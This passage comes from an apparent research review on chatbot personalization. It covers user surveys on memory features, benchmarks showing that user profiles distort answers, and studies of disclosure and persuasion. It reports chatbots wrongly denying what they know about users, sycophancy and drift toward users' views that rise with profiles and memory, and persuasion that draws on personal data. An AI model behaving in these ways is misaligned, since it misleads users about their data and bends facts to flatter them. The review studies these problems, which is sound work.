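After looking at their memory bank, 91% of the ChatGPT users in the audit said they would use the feature. They then asked the study's questions using their own accounts, and at the end only 26% chose to keep personalization on. The figures for Gemini were 92% and 27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that experiencing personalization changed people's minds far more than being told about it.

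The two figures behind this large drop come from different questions. The 91% answered yes to "Will you use this memory feature in your ChatGPT usage?" The later figure comes from the end of the study, when the researchers asked whether people wanted instructions for turning personalization off. Participants could ask for the instructions, say they already knew how and would do it themselves, or say they preferred to keep it on. Asking the question this way may have made turning it off seem like the normal thing to do. The researchers had also told everyone to turn memory on for the study and promised to explain later how to turn it off, so some people may just have been restoring their usual setting.

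It is also unclear what participants would have been reacting to. They had already read their memories when 91% said they would use the feature, so the memories alone can't explain the drop. They saw only their own answers, which often hardly differed from other people's. Asking the same question before and after, with a comparison group that used the chatbot with memory off, would show whether personalization had made people less willing to use the feature.

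Other evidence suggests that people can like personalization less once a system uses their information. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025), 450 people provided personal details, including some they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives. An AI agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat. People whose agent could use all the details reported more concern about privacy, less trust and less willingness to use the agent than those whose agent had none. The difference was smaller when the agent asked for approval before sending anything sensitive. However, an agent that might reveal people's secrets to others is a more obvious danger than a chatbot that adjusts its answers to the user.

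### Asking the chatbot what it knows

A user who wants to know what a chatbot has stored about them might ask it. Wang and colleagues tested this by having participants ask "What is my name?", because the answer is easy to check.

| Chatbot and user | Gave the right name | Gave a wrong name | Said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, user had supplied a name | 145 | 9 | 97 |
| ChatGPT, user had not | 21 | 15 | 113 |
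| Gemini, which probably had the name | 48 | 19 | 333 |

ChatGPT told 39% of the users who had supplied a name that it didn't know their name. It correctly named 21 people who said they hadn't supplied one, perhaps using their account details or earlier chats. Gemini told 83% of its users that it didn't know their name, although it probably had access to most of them through their Google accounts.

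Some of ChatGPT's denials may have been accurate. The researchers asked people, as they looked at their custom instructions, whether they had told ChatGPT their name. Someone who had mentioned it only in an old chat might also have said yes, in which case the model might never have received it. Either way, a denial is poor evidence that a chatbot has no information about the user. Inferred traits are probably harder to check, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models seldom identify them when asked.

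### Which inferences people accept

Most of these surveys concern information that users have given a chatbot. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied inferences that a model could draw from it. They built a tool that used up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations to infer things about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Each person chose about half of theirs, and the tool selected the rest from those it judged most sensitive.

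Participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, for which average comfort was 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One woman didn't dispute the tool's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she was startled that anyone could draw it from her chats.

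Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they rated as inaccurate, compared with 15 they rated as accurate. In one case, the tool took a detail from a job advertisement the user had pasted in and treated it as a fact about the user. Participants also thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know.

Comfort also depended on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot company would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it and 2.34 when outside tools would act on it. One participant took a different view, finding advert-style recommendations less intrusive "if you're not changing how it talks to you". For that person, personalization became creepy when the chatbot changed how it talked.

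These results seem to conflict with *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026), in which most of the 20 ChatGPT users interviewed were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had stored about them, and wanted to see and control more of it. But people can be comfortable with most of the information a system has about them and still object to one item. Chen and colleagues' participants were also reacting to information that ChatGPT had kept, while Monteiro and colleagues' tool made its own inferences, which ChatGPT may never have made or used. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were also unusually familiar with AI and had agreed to let the tool process their conversations, so average comfort in the general population could be lower.

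### Whether people want a chatbot to use their dialect

Speakers of minority dialects may object to a chatbot that ignores their way of speaking, or to one that imitates it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) argues that speakers of a dialect should decide whether a model uses it. Researchers who have asked dialect speakers have found that many prefer standard English, at least for some tasks.

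For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details such as the colour of a watch. A simulated chatbot suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

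Speakers of African American English preferred the standard version (*d* = 0.44). They also trusted it slightly more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and accepted slightly more of its suggestions (*d* = 0.12 to 0.21). Speakers of queer slang had no overall preference. They found the slang version more frustrating, but it gave them a stronger sense of interacting with someone.

People within each group also disagreed. One speaker of African American English said the dialect version's answers "felt more like me talking", while another said they sounded like a joke. One queer participant enjoyed being called "diva", but another thought the chatbot was mocking LGBTQ people. A chatbot that applied a group's average preference to all its members would use a style that many of them dislike.

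The main comparisons included only participants who perceived the dialect or slang as intended, roughly four-fifths of the total. People who found it unconvincing might have liked it even less. The suggestions were also prepared in advance, and participants never wrote to the chatbot in their own words, so its dialect was based on who they were rather than how they wrote. Someone who chooses to write in African American English might react differently to a reply in the same dialect, especially in a casual chat rather than a factual quiz.

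Users' preferences also depend on how strongly a chatbot uses a dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian, compared replies with strong dialect features to toned-down ones. They preferred the toned-down reply as a model's answer in 81% of comparisons and the stronger one in 4%. Their comments suggest that they found the stronger features natural for a user but inappropriate for an assistant. The comparison didn't include a reply in standard English, so it doesn't show whether they wanted a chatbot to use dialect at all.

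### When wishes conflict

How much personalization people say they want can depend on how researchers present the chatbot. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the chatbot was portrayed to some participants as a white woman called Kate and to others as a Black woman called Imani. Participants wanted personalization for 43.5% of questions with Kate and 40.6% of the same questions with Imani.

Participants also wrote their own rules for when a chatbot should personalize. The most common theme, in 22% of responses, was that it shouldn't do so for work, though this may be because the researchers had given "Personalize every time it's not related to work or my job" as an example. By contrast, 9% wanted personalization only for work. Many rules were too vague to follow, such as personalizing wherever "a unique response is required".

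Open questions without such examples have a different weakness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an imagined AI model. The instructions averaged 40 words, and people typically finished the whole survey in 13 minutes. The study therefore treats the instructions as what came to mind first, which recent news or experience could influence. Someone who doesn't mention political slant may never have considered that a chatbot could tailor it to them.

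People's behaviour can differ from their stated concerns too. Wang and colleagues invited ChatGPT users to share the contents of their memory banks, which could include health problems, drug use and details about their children. Among people with saved memories, 21% shared them for nothing and 44% did so for an extra 40 cents. Their privacy concerns may still have been sincere, since they may have trusted university researchers more than advertisers or had little to hide. But survey answers about privacy poorly predict what people will agree to for a small reward.

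## Tests of what user information adds and what it distorts

Personalization may make answers worse even for people who want it, so researchers also test whether information about the user improves a chatbot's answers or distorts them. To do this, they have to decide which parts of an answer should depend on the user.

### What may vary and what should not

A chatbot can reasonably adapt its examples, length and reading level to the reader, but its facts, estimates of risk and standards of judgement should stay the same unless a detail about the user is evidence about the right answer.

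Suppose a patient pastes in a chest scan report that mentions a 5-millimetre nodule in one lung, and asks what it means. Doctors, let us say, would put the chance of cancer at 1% for a typical patient with such a nodule. The chatbot might know other things about this patient:

| What the chatbot knows | What it may change | What it should not change |
|---|---|---|
| The patient left school at sixteen | Vocabulary, sentence length, background explanation | The size of the nodule, the risk, the advice on follow-up |
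| The patient is anxious | Tone, and the order of the facts | The risk, and whether it mentions cancer |
| The patient thinks doctors order too many scans | How much it discusses the drawbacks of another scan | The risk, and what medical guidelines recommend |
| The patient smoked for thirty years | The risk, and perhaps the advice on follow-up | The standard for deciding which risks need follow-up |

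Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, so a chatbot that gave a smoker and a non-smoker the same estimate would be wrong. Framing is harder to judge. "Ninety-nine in a hundred of these are harmless" and "one in a hundred is cancer" describe the same risk, and a chatbot could reasonably begin with the first for an anxious patient. But leaving out the follow-up scan to avoid alarming the patient would make them less safe.

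### The case for adapting

Simpler wording seems to help patients understand radiology reports. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which models rewrote reports for patients. Lay readers rated their understanding at 4.0 out of 5 for the rewritten reports and 2.2 for the originals. Clinicians gave the rewritten reports an average of 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, but 7.2% contained errors, even though the rewriting was meant to change only the wording. Two of the studies also counted clinically significant errors, which appeared in 0.9% of reports.

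*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study of 4,563 people that tested whether readers understood a text, not just whether they felt they did. Participants who read texts simplified by Google's Gemini answered 48.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the originals. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

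These studies support plain language more than personalization, because the simplified texts weren't tailored to individual readers. A patient can also ask for plain language, in which case the chatbot adapts only to the message. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomized trial, the prompt "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" produced a version that improved patients' understanding.

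Information about the reader is more useful if different readers need different versions. *Know Your Audience* (2024), which shares its title with the 2023 test of reading levels, found that plain science summaries worked better for people who knew little about a topic, and more complex ones for people who knew more. The plain versions often contained less information, and knowledgeable readers were more likely to skip parts of them. Guidroz and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem because they excluded people with a background in the subject.

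*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) found that users were less satisfied when a model underestimated their expertise, especially on complex tasks. The finding is a correlation, and GPT-4 estimated both the users' expertise and their satisfaction.

Models don't always write at the education level they are asked to. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 wrote explanations for three levels of education, and people acting as educators matched them to the intended level only about half the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

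### Models trained on a user's own ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people prefer personalized models. The researchers brought back 530 participants from the PRISM study, who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. One was unmodified, and one received a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers had trained the other two on PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a separate adjustment for each person.

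| Model | Chosen as the best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a personal adjustment | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People preferred the model trained on their own ratings to the unmodified one, but about three-quarters of the improvement also appeared in the model trained on everyone's ratings. The personal adjustment added only about 1.5 points out of 100. Adding a description of the user made the results worse, partly because the model with the description wrote the shortest replies and participants tended to prefer longer ones.

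Participants also chose which of the first replies felt most personalized, a fairly direct test of whether people recognise adaptation. The four models ranked in the same order as they did for favourite reply. The model given a description of the participant came last, and the model trained on pooled ratings, which had no information about individual participants, came second. In 79% of trials, people chose the same reply as their favourite and as the most personalized. They may be treating a good answer as a sign that the chatbot knows them.

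Training on ratings also had a drawback. An AI judge scored the two trained models about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after controlling for length.

### Personalized answers from real conversations

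Commercial chatbots usually personalize by adding information about the user to the prompt, the method that did worst in PRISM-X. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined this method in three stages, using 550 conversations. A model first extracted lasting facts about WildChat users from their conversations. Other models then decided which of these were relevant to a new request, and finally wrote personalized answers. Human annotators checked each stage.

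Errors began at the first stage, when the model extracted facts about users. When annotators were unsure about an extracted fact, the most common reason (53.9% of cases) was that the model had generalized too far from limited evidence. For example, it concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16.1% of cases, it mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as when it attributed five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter to the user. GPT-5.4 classified these errors, so the percentages are approximate.

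At the second stage, annotators judged about 20% of the facts to be relevant to a given request, while the five models tested chose 40% to 60%. The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did, so consulting several models would not have corrected the bias.

In the last stage, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as equal to or worse than generic ones. On average, answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral, and those from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, scored below it.

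Several open models used as judges gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". People hardly cared whether an answer did this. Benchmarks that use such judges may therefore reward the appearance of personalization.

The main weakness of this study is that three annotators judged the answers on behalf of strangers, who might have valued details the annotators did not. In PRISM-X, people judged answers written for them, yet they also preferred the unmodified model to the one given a description of them. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that adding a profile to the prompt usually improves an answer.

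### Irrelevant details and missing options

A profile can also do harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The benchmark, called PRISK, contains 3,000 questions and scenarios. Models answered with no information about the user, with passages from earlier conversations, with a profile of ten traits such as age, health and mood, or with both. These are the average scores across the 13 models, where 100 is best:

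| What the benchmark measured | No user information | Earlier conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including the options useful to this user | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Not drifting toward the user's views | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The drop in the first row is partly built into the test, since a model with no profile has no personal details to mention. But the models differed widely when given a profile, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring 97 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 12. A profile also reduced accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, whose answers did not depend on the user. Those losses are the clearest violation of the rule that facts should stay the same.

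The second row shows that answers written using a user's profile omitted more than half of the options that would have been useful to that user. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a short list can be better than a long one. But which useful options a model omitted depended on user traits such as gender, age and physical health.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with memory. They tested six models with four memory systems on 1,700 items about 20 simulated users. The items measured whether models brought up irrelevant memories, repeated themselves across related questions, or agreed with false or one-sided statements. Adding memory lowered each model's scores by 26% to 61%. GPT-4o-mini's overall score fell from 83 to 56 with a simple system that retrieved old passages, and to 40 with one that built a more elaborate picture of the user. But about half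 the items concern repetition, which may bother some users more than others.

The memory systems retrieved something even when nothing was relevant. In one test item, a user who often discusses cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages. Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the context contributes to the model's processing. Models gave memories more than twice as much attention as the question, even after adjusting for length. This fits the idea that memories draw attention away from the question, but high attention alone doesn't prove that the memories caused the bad answers.

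In PRISK, by contrast, earlier conversations rarely led models to mention irrelevant details, probably in part because its memory system first checked whether a question needed any memories.

### Agreement and perspective

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversation histories to study two kinds of sycophancy: agreeing with the user and presenting an issue from the user's point of view. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and compared the models' answers with and without them.

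The agreement test used ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault on the writer's part. Without a history, the five models gave sycophantic answers between 30% and 73% of the time. Adding a memory profile drawn from the student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

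The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may have caused some of the increase. The full conversations had smaller effects on the three models that the profile had affected, raising the rate by 12 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Conversations that contained nothing about the student raised it by 9 and 5 points. Much of the effect of a long history may therefore come from the extra text rather than from information about the user.

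The results for perspective were different. Students rated how closely each model's explanations of US policies reflected their own politics, on a four-point scale. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference on average. The researchers also asked each model to guess the student's politics, and the student rated the guess. When the guess was very accurate, explanations reflected the student's views more closely than when the model declined to guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A model can agree with anyone, but it apparently has to infer a person's views correctly before it can mirror them.

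Students saw the two explanations side by side and rated them differently in 48% of pairs. Jain and colleagues didn't include pairs in which both explanations came from a model without a history, so it is unclear how many ratings would have differed by chance.

PRISK produced much larger shifts in perspective, probably because its profiles stated the user's preference outright. When Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preference, 94.8% of the sycophantic responses they tested switched to the opposite side. The amount of text hardly changed, so extra text can't explain that result.

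### Unequal accuracy

Tests of dialect and schooling have found that some users get less accurate answers than others. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in how models interpret emotions. The researchers used a standard test whose questions are about people other than the user, such as what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. The correct answer is joy, whoever is asking. Annotators first removed nine of the 42 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background.

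The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles and gave them to 15 models as memories. Most models became less accurate with either version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.9% without a profile to 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 84.9% to 81.6% and 76.6%. Six models did significantly better for advantaged users, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, did better for disadvantaged users.

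Whether Claude had a user profile mattered much more than which kind of profile it was. The gap between its two groups of users was worth less than one question on a 33-question test. Small gaps could still add up for someone who often asks a chatbot for emotional advice, but the models tested are now old and differed in the direction of their bias.

### Using only relevant memories

One remedy is to keep irrelevant user information from reaching the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to choose the facts about a user that people would consider relevant. Training raised the share of its chosen facts that annotators judged relevant from 27% to 61%. For example, the untrained model selected the fact that a user was creative for use in answering a simple factual question, and the trained model left it out. But the trained model also missed more information that could have helped,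 as the share of relevant facts it found fell from 94% to 67%.

Instead of training a model, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, had it reason about what the user meant. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The model lists possible intentions, such as wanting rhythmic music or wanting any restful sound.
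2. For each intention, it imagines how this user would have phrased the request.
3. It ranks the intentions by how closely the imagined request matches the real one.
4. It also ranks them by how plausible they are given the user's preferences, and picks the intention with the best combined rank.

Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so, so not mentioning it makes that intention less likely. On the researchers' benchmark, the method reduced the severity of errors by 26% compared with the best alternative. It also fixed about 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant. However, slightly more answers ignored a relevant preference, and testing on known failures can't measure how often the method would make a good answer worse.

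Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added filters to existing memory systems. The most effective filters improved scores on OP-Bench by up to 20%, but often lowered scores on a separate test of useful memory, by up to 8.5%. The filters that preserved useful memory improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

A model can also be told to consider whether it needs the user's information before answering. When Wang and colleagues tried this with both a profile and earlier conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91. The other problems were harder to fix, so a profile can still affect what an answer recommends even when the answer doesn't mention it. GPT-5.4-mini's score for including useful options rose only from 39 to 45, compared with 87 when it had no user information. Its score for not drifting toward the user's views rose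 from 20 to 48, still far below its original 99.5.

### Checking facts about the user

Choosing relevant memories doesn't help if the memories are wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to flag facts that a conversation didn't adequately support, and had the original model revise or remove them. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%.

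The classifier caught 93% of the problematic facts, but about four in ten of the facts it flagged were acceptable, so the chatbot could lose or weaken some accurate information. The check also compares a fact only with the conversation it came from, so it can't detect that a user has since changed jobs or was joking.

### Training for consistent answers

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer when irrelevant details about the user change. Fang and colleagues paired general questions with random user profiles and collected several answers to each. They then trained two small models to prefer correct answers that the profile hadn't influenced. Requiring correctness matters because a model could also be consistent by giving every user the same wrong answer.

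After training on only 500 examples, the accuracy gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users shrank from 1.7 to 0.4 percentage points for Qwen 3 1.7B. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap went from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 points in favour of disadvantaged ones, so training reversed the bias without removing it. Both models became more accurate on the emotion test but worse at following instructions, with Qwen's score falling by 2.1 points and Gemma's by 4.1. The preferred answers also had to state that the profile was irrelevant, which would be tiresome in ordinary conversation.

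Fang and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models could use a profile when it was relevant. A model that ignored every detail about its users would pass a consistency test, but it would give a smoker and a non-smoker the same estimate for a lung nodule. A better test would vary relevant and irrelevant details separately and check that the estimate changes with smoking history but not with schooling.

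## Whether adaptation should be disclosed or limited

A developer can train a model to take a patient's smoking into account and ignore their schooling, but someone first has to decide which details should count. Jin and colleagues suggest three questions for deciding this, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy. Does the personalized answer do more good than the general one, and for whom? Does using this trait for this purpose break a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination? Would people accept the practice after discussing it, and do users know about it and consent?

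The benefits of adaptation can conflict with the need for consent. For example, plainer wording might help a user who never agreed to let the chatbot guess their education. Jin and colleagues recommend judging each kind of use separately, but a company with millions of users also needs general rules.

### Four positions

The most permissive view is that a chatbot should adapt freely because all good communicators do. A doctor describes the same scan differently to a colleague, a frightened patient and a child, and nobody expects the doctor to announce it. Answers that aren't adapted to the user aren't neutral either, because they suit a default reader, who in models' output tends to be male, European and middle-income.

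OpenAI's current guidance to its models comes close to this view. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. When possible, it should use the information "silently or naturally".

However, a doctor adapts to a few people at a time, who can compare what they were told, while a chatbot adapts to millions in private, under one company's control. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger of private messages in political advertising. When only the sender and the recipient see a message, opponents can't dispute it, and a party can make contradictory promises to different voters. A chatbot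 creates a similar problem when it tells a tenant that rent control works and a property manager that it doesn't, even if nobody intended it.

A stricter position is that chatbots may adapt their style but not their substance. This would keep the benefits of plain language while guaranteeing everyone the same facts, risk estimates and verdicts. Outsiders could check whether a company was following the rule by comparing the answers different users got. OpenAI and Anthropic both have similar rules.

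Framing is the difficult case because it is partly style and partly substance. In the Princeton election audit, ChatGPT's slant seemed to come from what its answers emphasized, so every statement in them could have been true. Style alone can also influence people. Carrella and colleagues cite research in which language models made arguments more persuasive by matching the arguments' linguistic features to the reader's preferences.

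People also disagree about what counts as style. When OpenAI retired much of its style guidance in October 2026, Mowshowitz objected that the deleted material included an instruction to "love humanity", which he didn't consider style.

Others would let a chatbot adapt only to what users have stated or chosen. One reason is that targeting can exploit sensitive traits, such as sexual orientation, that a company has inferred without a person's knowledge or consent, as Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*. According to Carrella and colleagues, people are less willing to accept targeting based on inferred information than on information they provided. A nurse who has told a chatbot her occupation can understand why its medical answers are technical, and can tell it to stop tailoring them to her job.

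But a model can't easily avoid making inferences. It has to interpret "What colour is a football?", and the spelling is evidence of which kind of ball the user means. Even when users state information themselves, a model can infer more from it, as when ChatGPT inferred a broader political outlook from a few opinions, or give stereotyped answers, as in Wang and colleagues' laboratory tests. A rule that relies on users to speak up would also do little for people who would benefit from simpler language but are embarrassed to ask for it.

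The last position allows adaptation to inferred traits but requires the chatbot to disclose it every time. These inferences are often wrong, and users can't correct them without knowing about them. The TalkTuner dashboard, which displayed a model's estimates of its user and let the user change them, shows one form this disclosure could take.

The main objection to disclosure is that nobody may know what to disclose. A probe can find a user's trait in a model's activations even if the trait had no effect on the answer, and a model's own account of what information it has about a user is unreliable. Disclosure can also be unpleasant, since few people would want to read that an answer was short because they seemed poorly educated, especially if someone else could see the screen. Disclosure would achieve little if people were just as easily influenced after being told about the adaptation.

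### How much influence tailoring adds

The argument for limits is stronger if tailoring makes a chatbot more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues summarize two studies whose results seem to conflict on this. In the first, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to match people's personality traits or political ideology. People found these messages more persuasive than untailored ones, and the tailored messages also had more effect on outcomes such as how much people were willing to pay or donate.

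The second study, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), tested conversations about political issues. The researchers personalized the chatbot's arguments using people's demographic details or initial opinions. They did this through instructions, further training, and a separate model trained to predict which replies would persuade a particular person. Personalization had a small effect compared with the size of the model, how its developers trained it, and which rhetorical strategies it was told to use.

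Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Matz and colleagues asked whether tailoring has an effect, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked how large the effect is compared with other influences. A clear effect can still be small. Matz and colleagues also relied partly on how persuasive people found a message, which may differ from how much it changes their opinion on a political issue.

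The information differed as well. A personality profile might suggest an emotional appeal that age and gender would not. The format may matter even more. A single message is written before the reader can reply, so it can only be tailored with a profile. In a conversation, people reveal their concerns, and a chatbot can respond to them without a profile. Jiang and colleagues' debates fit this explanation, since most of GPT-4o's change of position occurred without any personal information. If this explanation is right, adapting to what people write already provides much of the persuasive benefit that adapting to their personal information would add.

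By contrast, Carrella and colleagues cite a study of debates in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponent, had 81.7% higher odds of changing that person's mind than a human debater did. If a human debater persuaded 30% of people, GPT-4 would persuade about 44%. Its advantage shrank considerably without the personal information, so a profile did seem to help in these conversations.

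Research on tailored messages in general suggests a modest effect. Carrella and colleagues cite a review of more than 700 experimental tests in which the average correlation between tailoring and people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour was about 0.20, meaning that tailoring accounted for about 4% of the variation in those outcomes.

Whether a modest effect matters depends on how many people it reaches. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their personality. In the researchers' simulation of 100,000 readers, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people, and going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. The researchers note that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections.

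Those figures count people as persuaded if their rating of an ad passes the midpoint of a five-point scale, which is much weaker evidence of persuasion than a changed vote. Stafford adds in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that, in the same data, the differences between ads and between people were far larger than the effect of tailoring. A campaign would therefore gain more from writing a better ad than from tailoring a weak one, but it could do both, and language models make tailoring cheap.

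Personalization can also change how people see a chatbot without making its arguments more convincing. Akbulut and colleagues describe a long-term experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which access to earlier chats didn't make a chatbot more engaging or likeable, or affect people's social and emotional health. But it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and more inclined to think AI is conscious. If people take advice from a friend less critically, this could increase a chatbot's influence in a way that tests of single messages would miss.

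### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure can take several forms, which give users different information:

| Form of disclosure | What the user learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | The chatbot may adapt to its users | Whether it adapted this answer |
| Notice on an answer | Personal information may have affected this answer | What the answer would otherwise have been |
| Inspectable profile | What the chatbot has stored or inferred | Which answers the profile changed, and how |
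| Unpersonalized answer alongside | What the chatbot says without the information | Which differences are due to chance |

Carrella and colleagues tested the equivalent of a disclosure notice on a chatbot's answer in three experiments with 1,767 people in total. They showed participants only the text of real political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model had scored each ad by how much it would appeal to people high in openness to experience, one of the Big Five personality traits. The participants had all scored either high or low on openness, so the researchers could pick ads that suited them.

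Each person rated 15 ads for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Five ads didn't suit their personality, five did, and another five did but came with a pop-up they had to close. In the later experiments, the pop-up began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

| Experiment | Advantage of targeted ads, in points | Reduction when the warning appeared |
|---|---|---|
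| 1 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Targeted ads had a statistically significant advantage in all three experiments. The warning made a significant difference only in the last one, and only narrowly (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect. They suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that an ad suited them.

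That conclusion is a little too strong. The researchers treated any change of up to 0.126 points as practically equivalent to none, but the advantage of targeting in Experiment 2a was only 0.149 points. By that standard, a warning could remove most of the advantage and still count as having no effect. Averaging the three experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an advantage of about 0.18 points and a reduction in it of about 0.04. The warning may therefore have removed around a quarter of the advantage, though the estimate is uncertain. The paper's title, which says only that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage, describes the evidence better.

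The experiments also can't show whether a general notice works. All participants learned about microtargeting, either from the instructions or from the pop-ups, and the researchers told them that only some of the targeted ads would carry a warning. This may have made them more suspicious of every ad. Because the researchers compared ads seen by the same person, they measured only what the pop-up added to that general awareness. A comparison with a separate group that knew nothing about targeting would have shown the combined effect of the awareness and the pop-up.

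The warnings might have had more effect if the targeting had seemed more objectionable. Participants knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had filled in earlier. People might react more strongly to learning that a chatbot had inferred their personality from private conversations.

Some evidence supports helping people understand their own profile. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that telling people about their personality before showing them ads made them better at detecting the ones that targeted it. But as Carrella and colleagues point out, that study didn't measure persuasion, so it doesn't show that people who recognise targeting can resist it.

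Wang and colleagues doubt that tools of this kind are enough for chatbots. They argue that transparency, lists of memories and explicit instructions all depend too much on the user, and that companies need to make structural changes instead. Many users in their audit hadn't known that ChatGPT kept a list of memories.

Showing users an unpersonalized answer alongside the personalized one would give them a baseline for comparison, which they normally lack. For example, the Michigan Democrat whose chatbot recommended a candidate would have seen a balanced answer next to the recommendation.

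Showing both answers would work better for large changes in individual answers than for changes as small as the average shift in the Princeton audit, because users could learn almost nothing about such small changes from one pair. They might also mistake chance differences for personalization. Finding small but consistent changes requires an audit of many accounts.

It would also be hard to produce an unpersonalized answer. A company can leave out stored memories about the user, but it can't remove clues in the user's own wording without rewriting the question. It would also be hard to write a notice saying how an answer was personalized. The company knows which memories it gave the model, but to find out which ones affected the answer, it would have to generate several answers with and without each one.

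Results from political ads may not carry over to chatbots, because people ask chatbots for help but don't ask to see ads. They may welcome a notice that an answer takes account of their allergies. Making an answer less persuasive isn't always desirable, for example when the answer encourages someone to see a doctor. A trial with chatbot users should therefore also measure whether each form of disclosure helps people correct wrong assumptions and find considerations that an answer left out.

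### Developers' rules and controls

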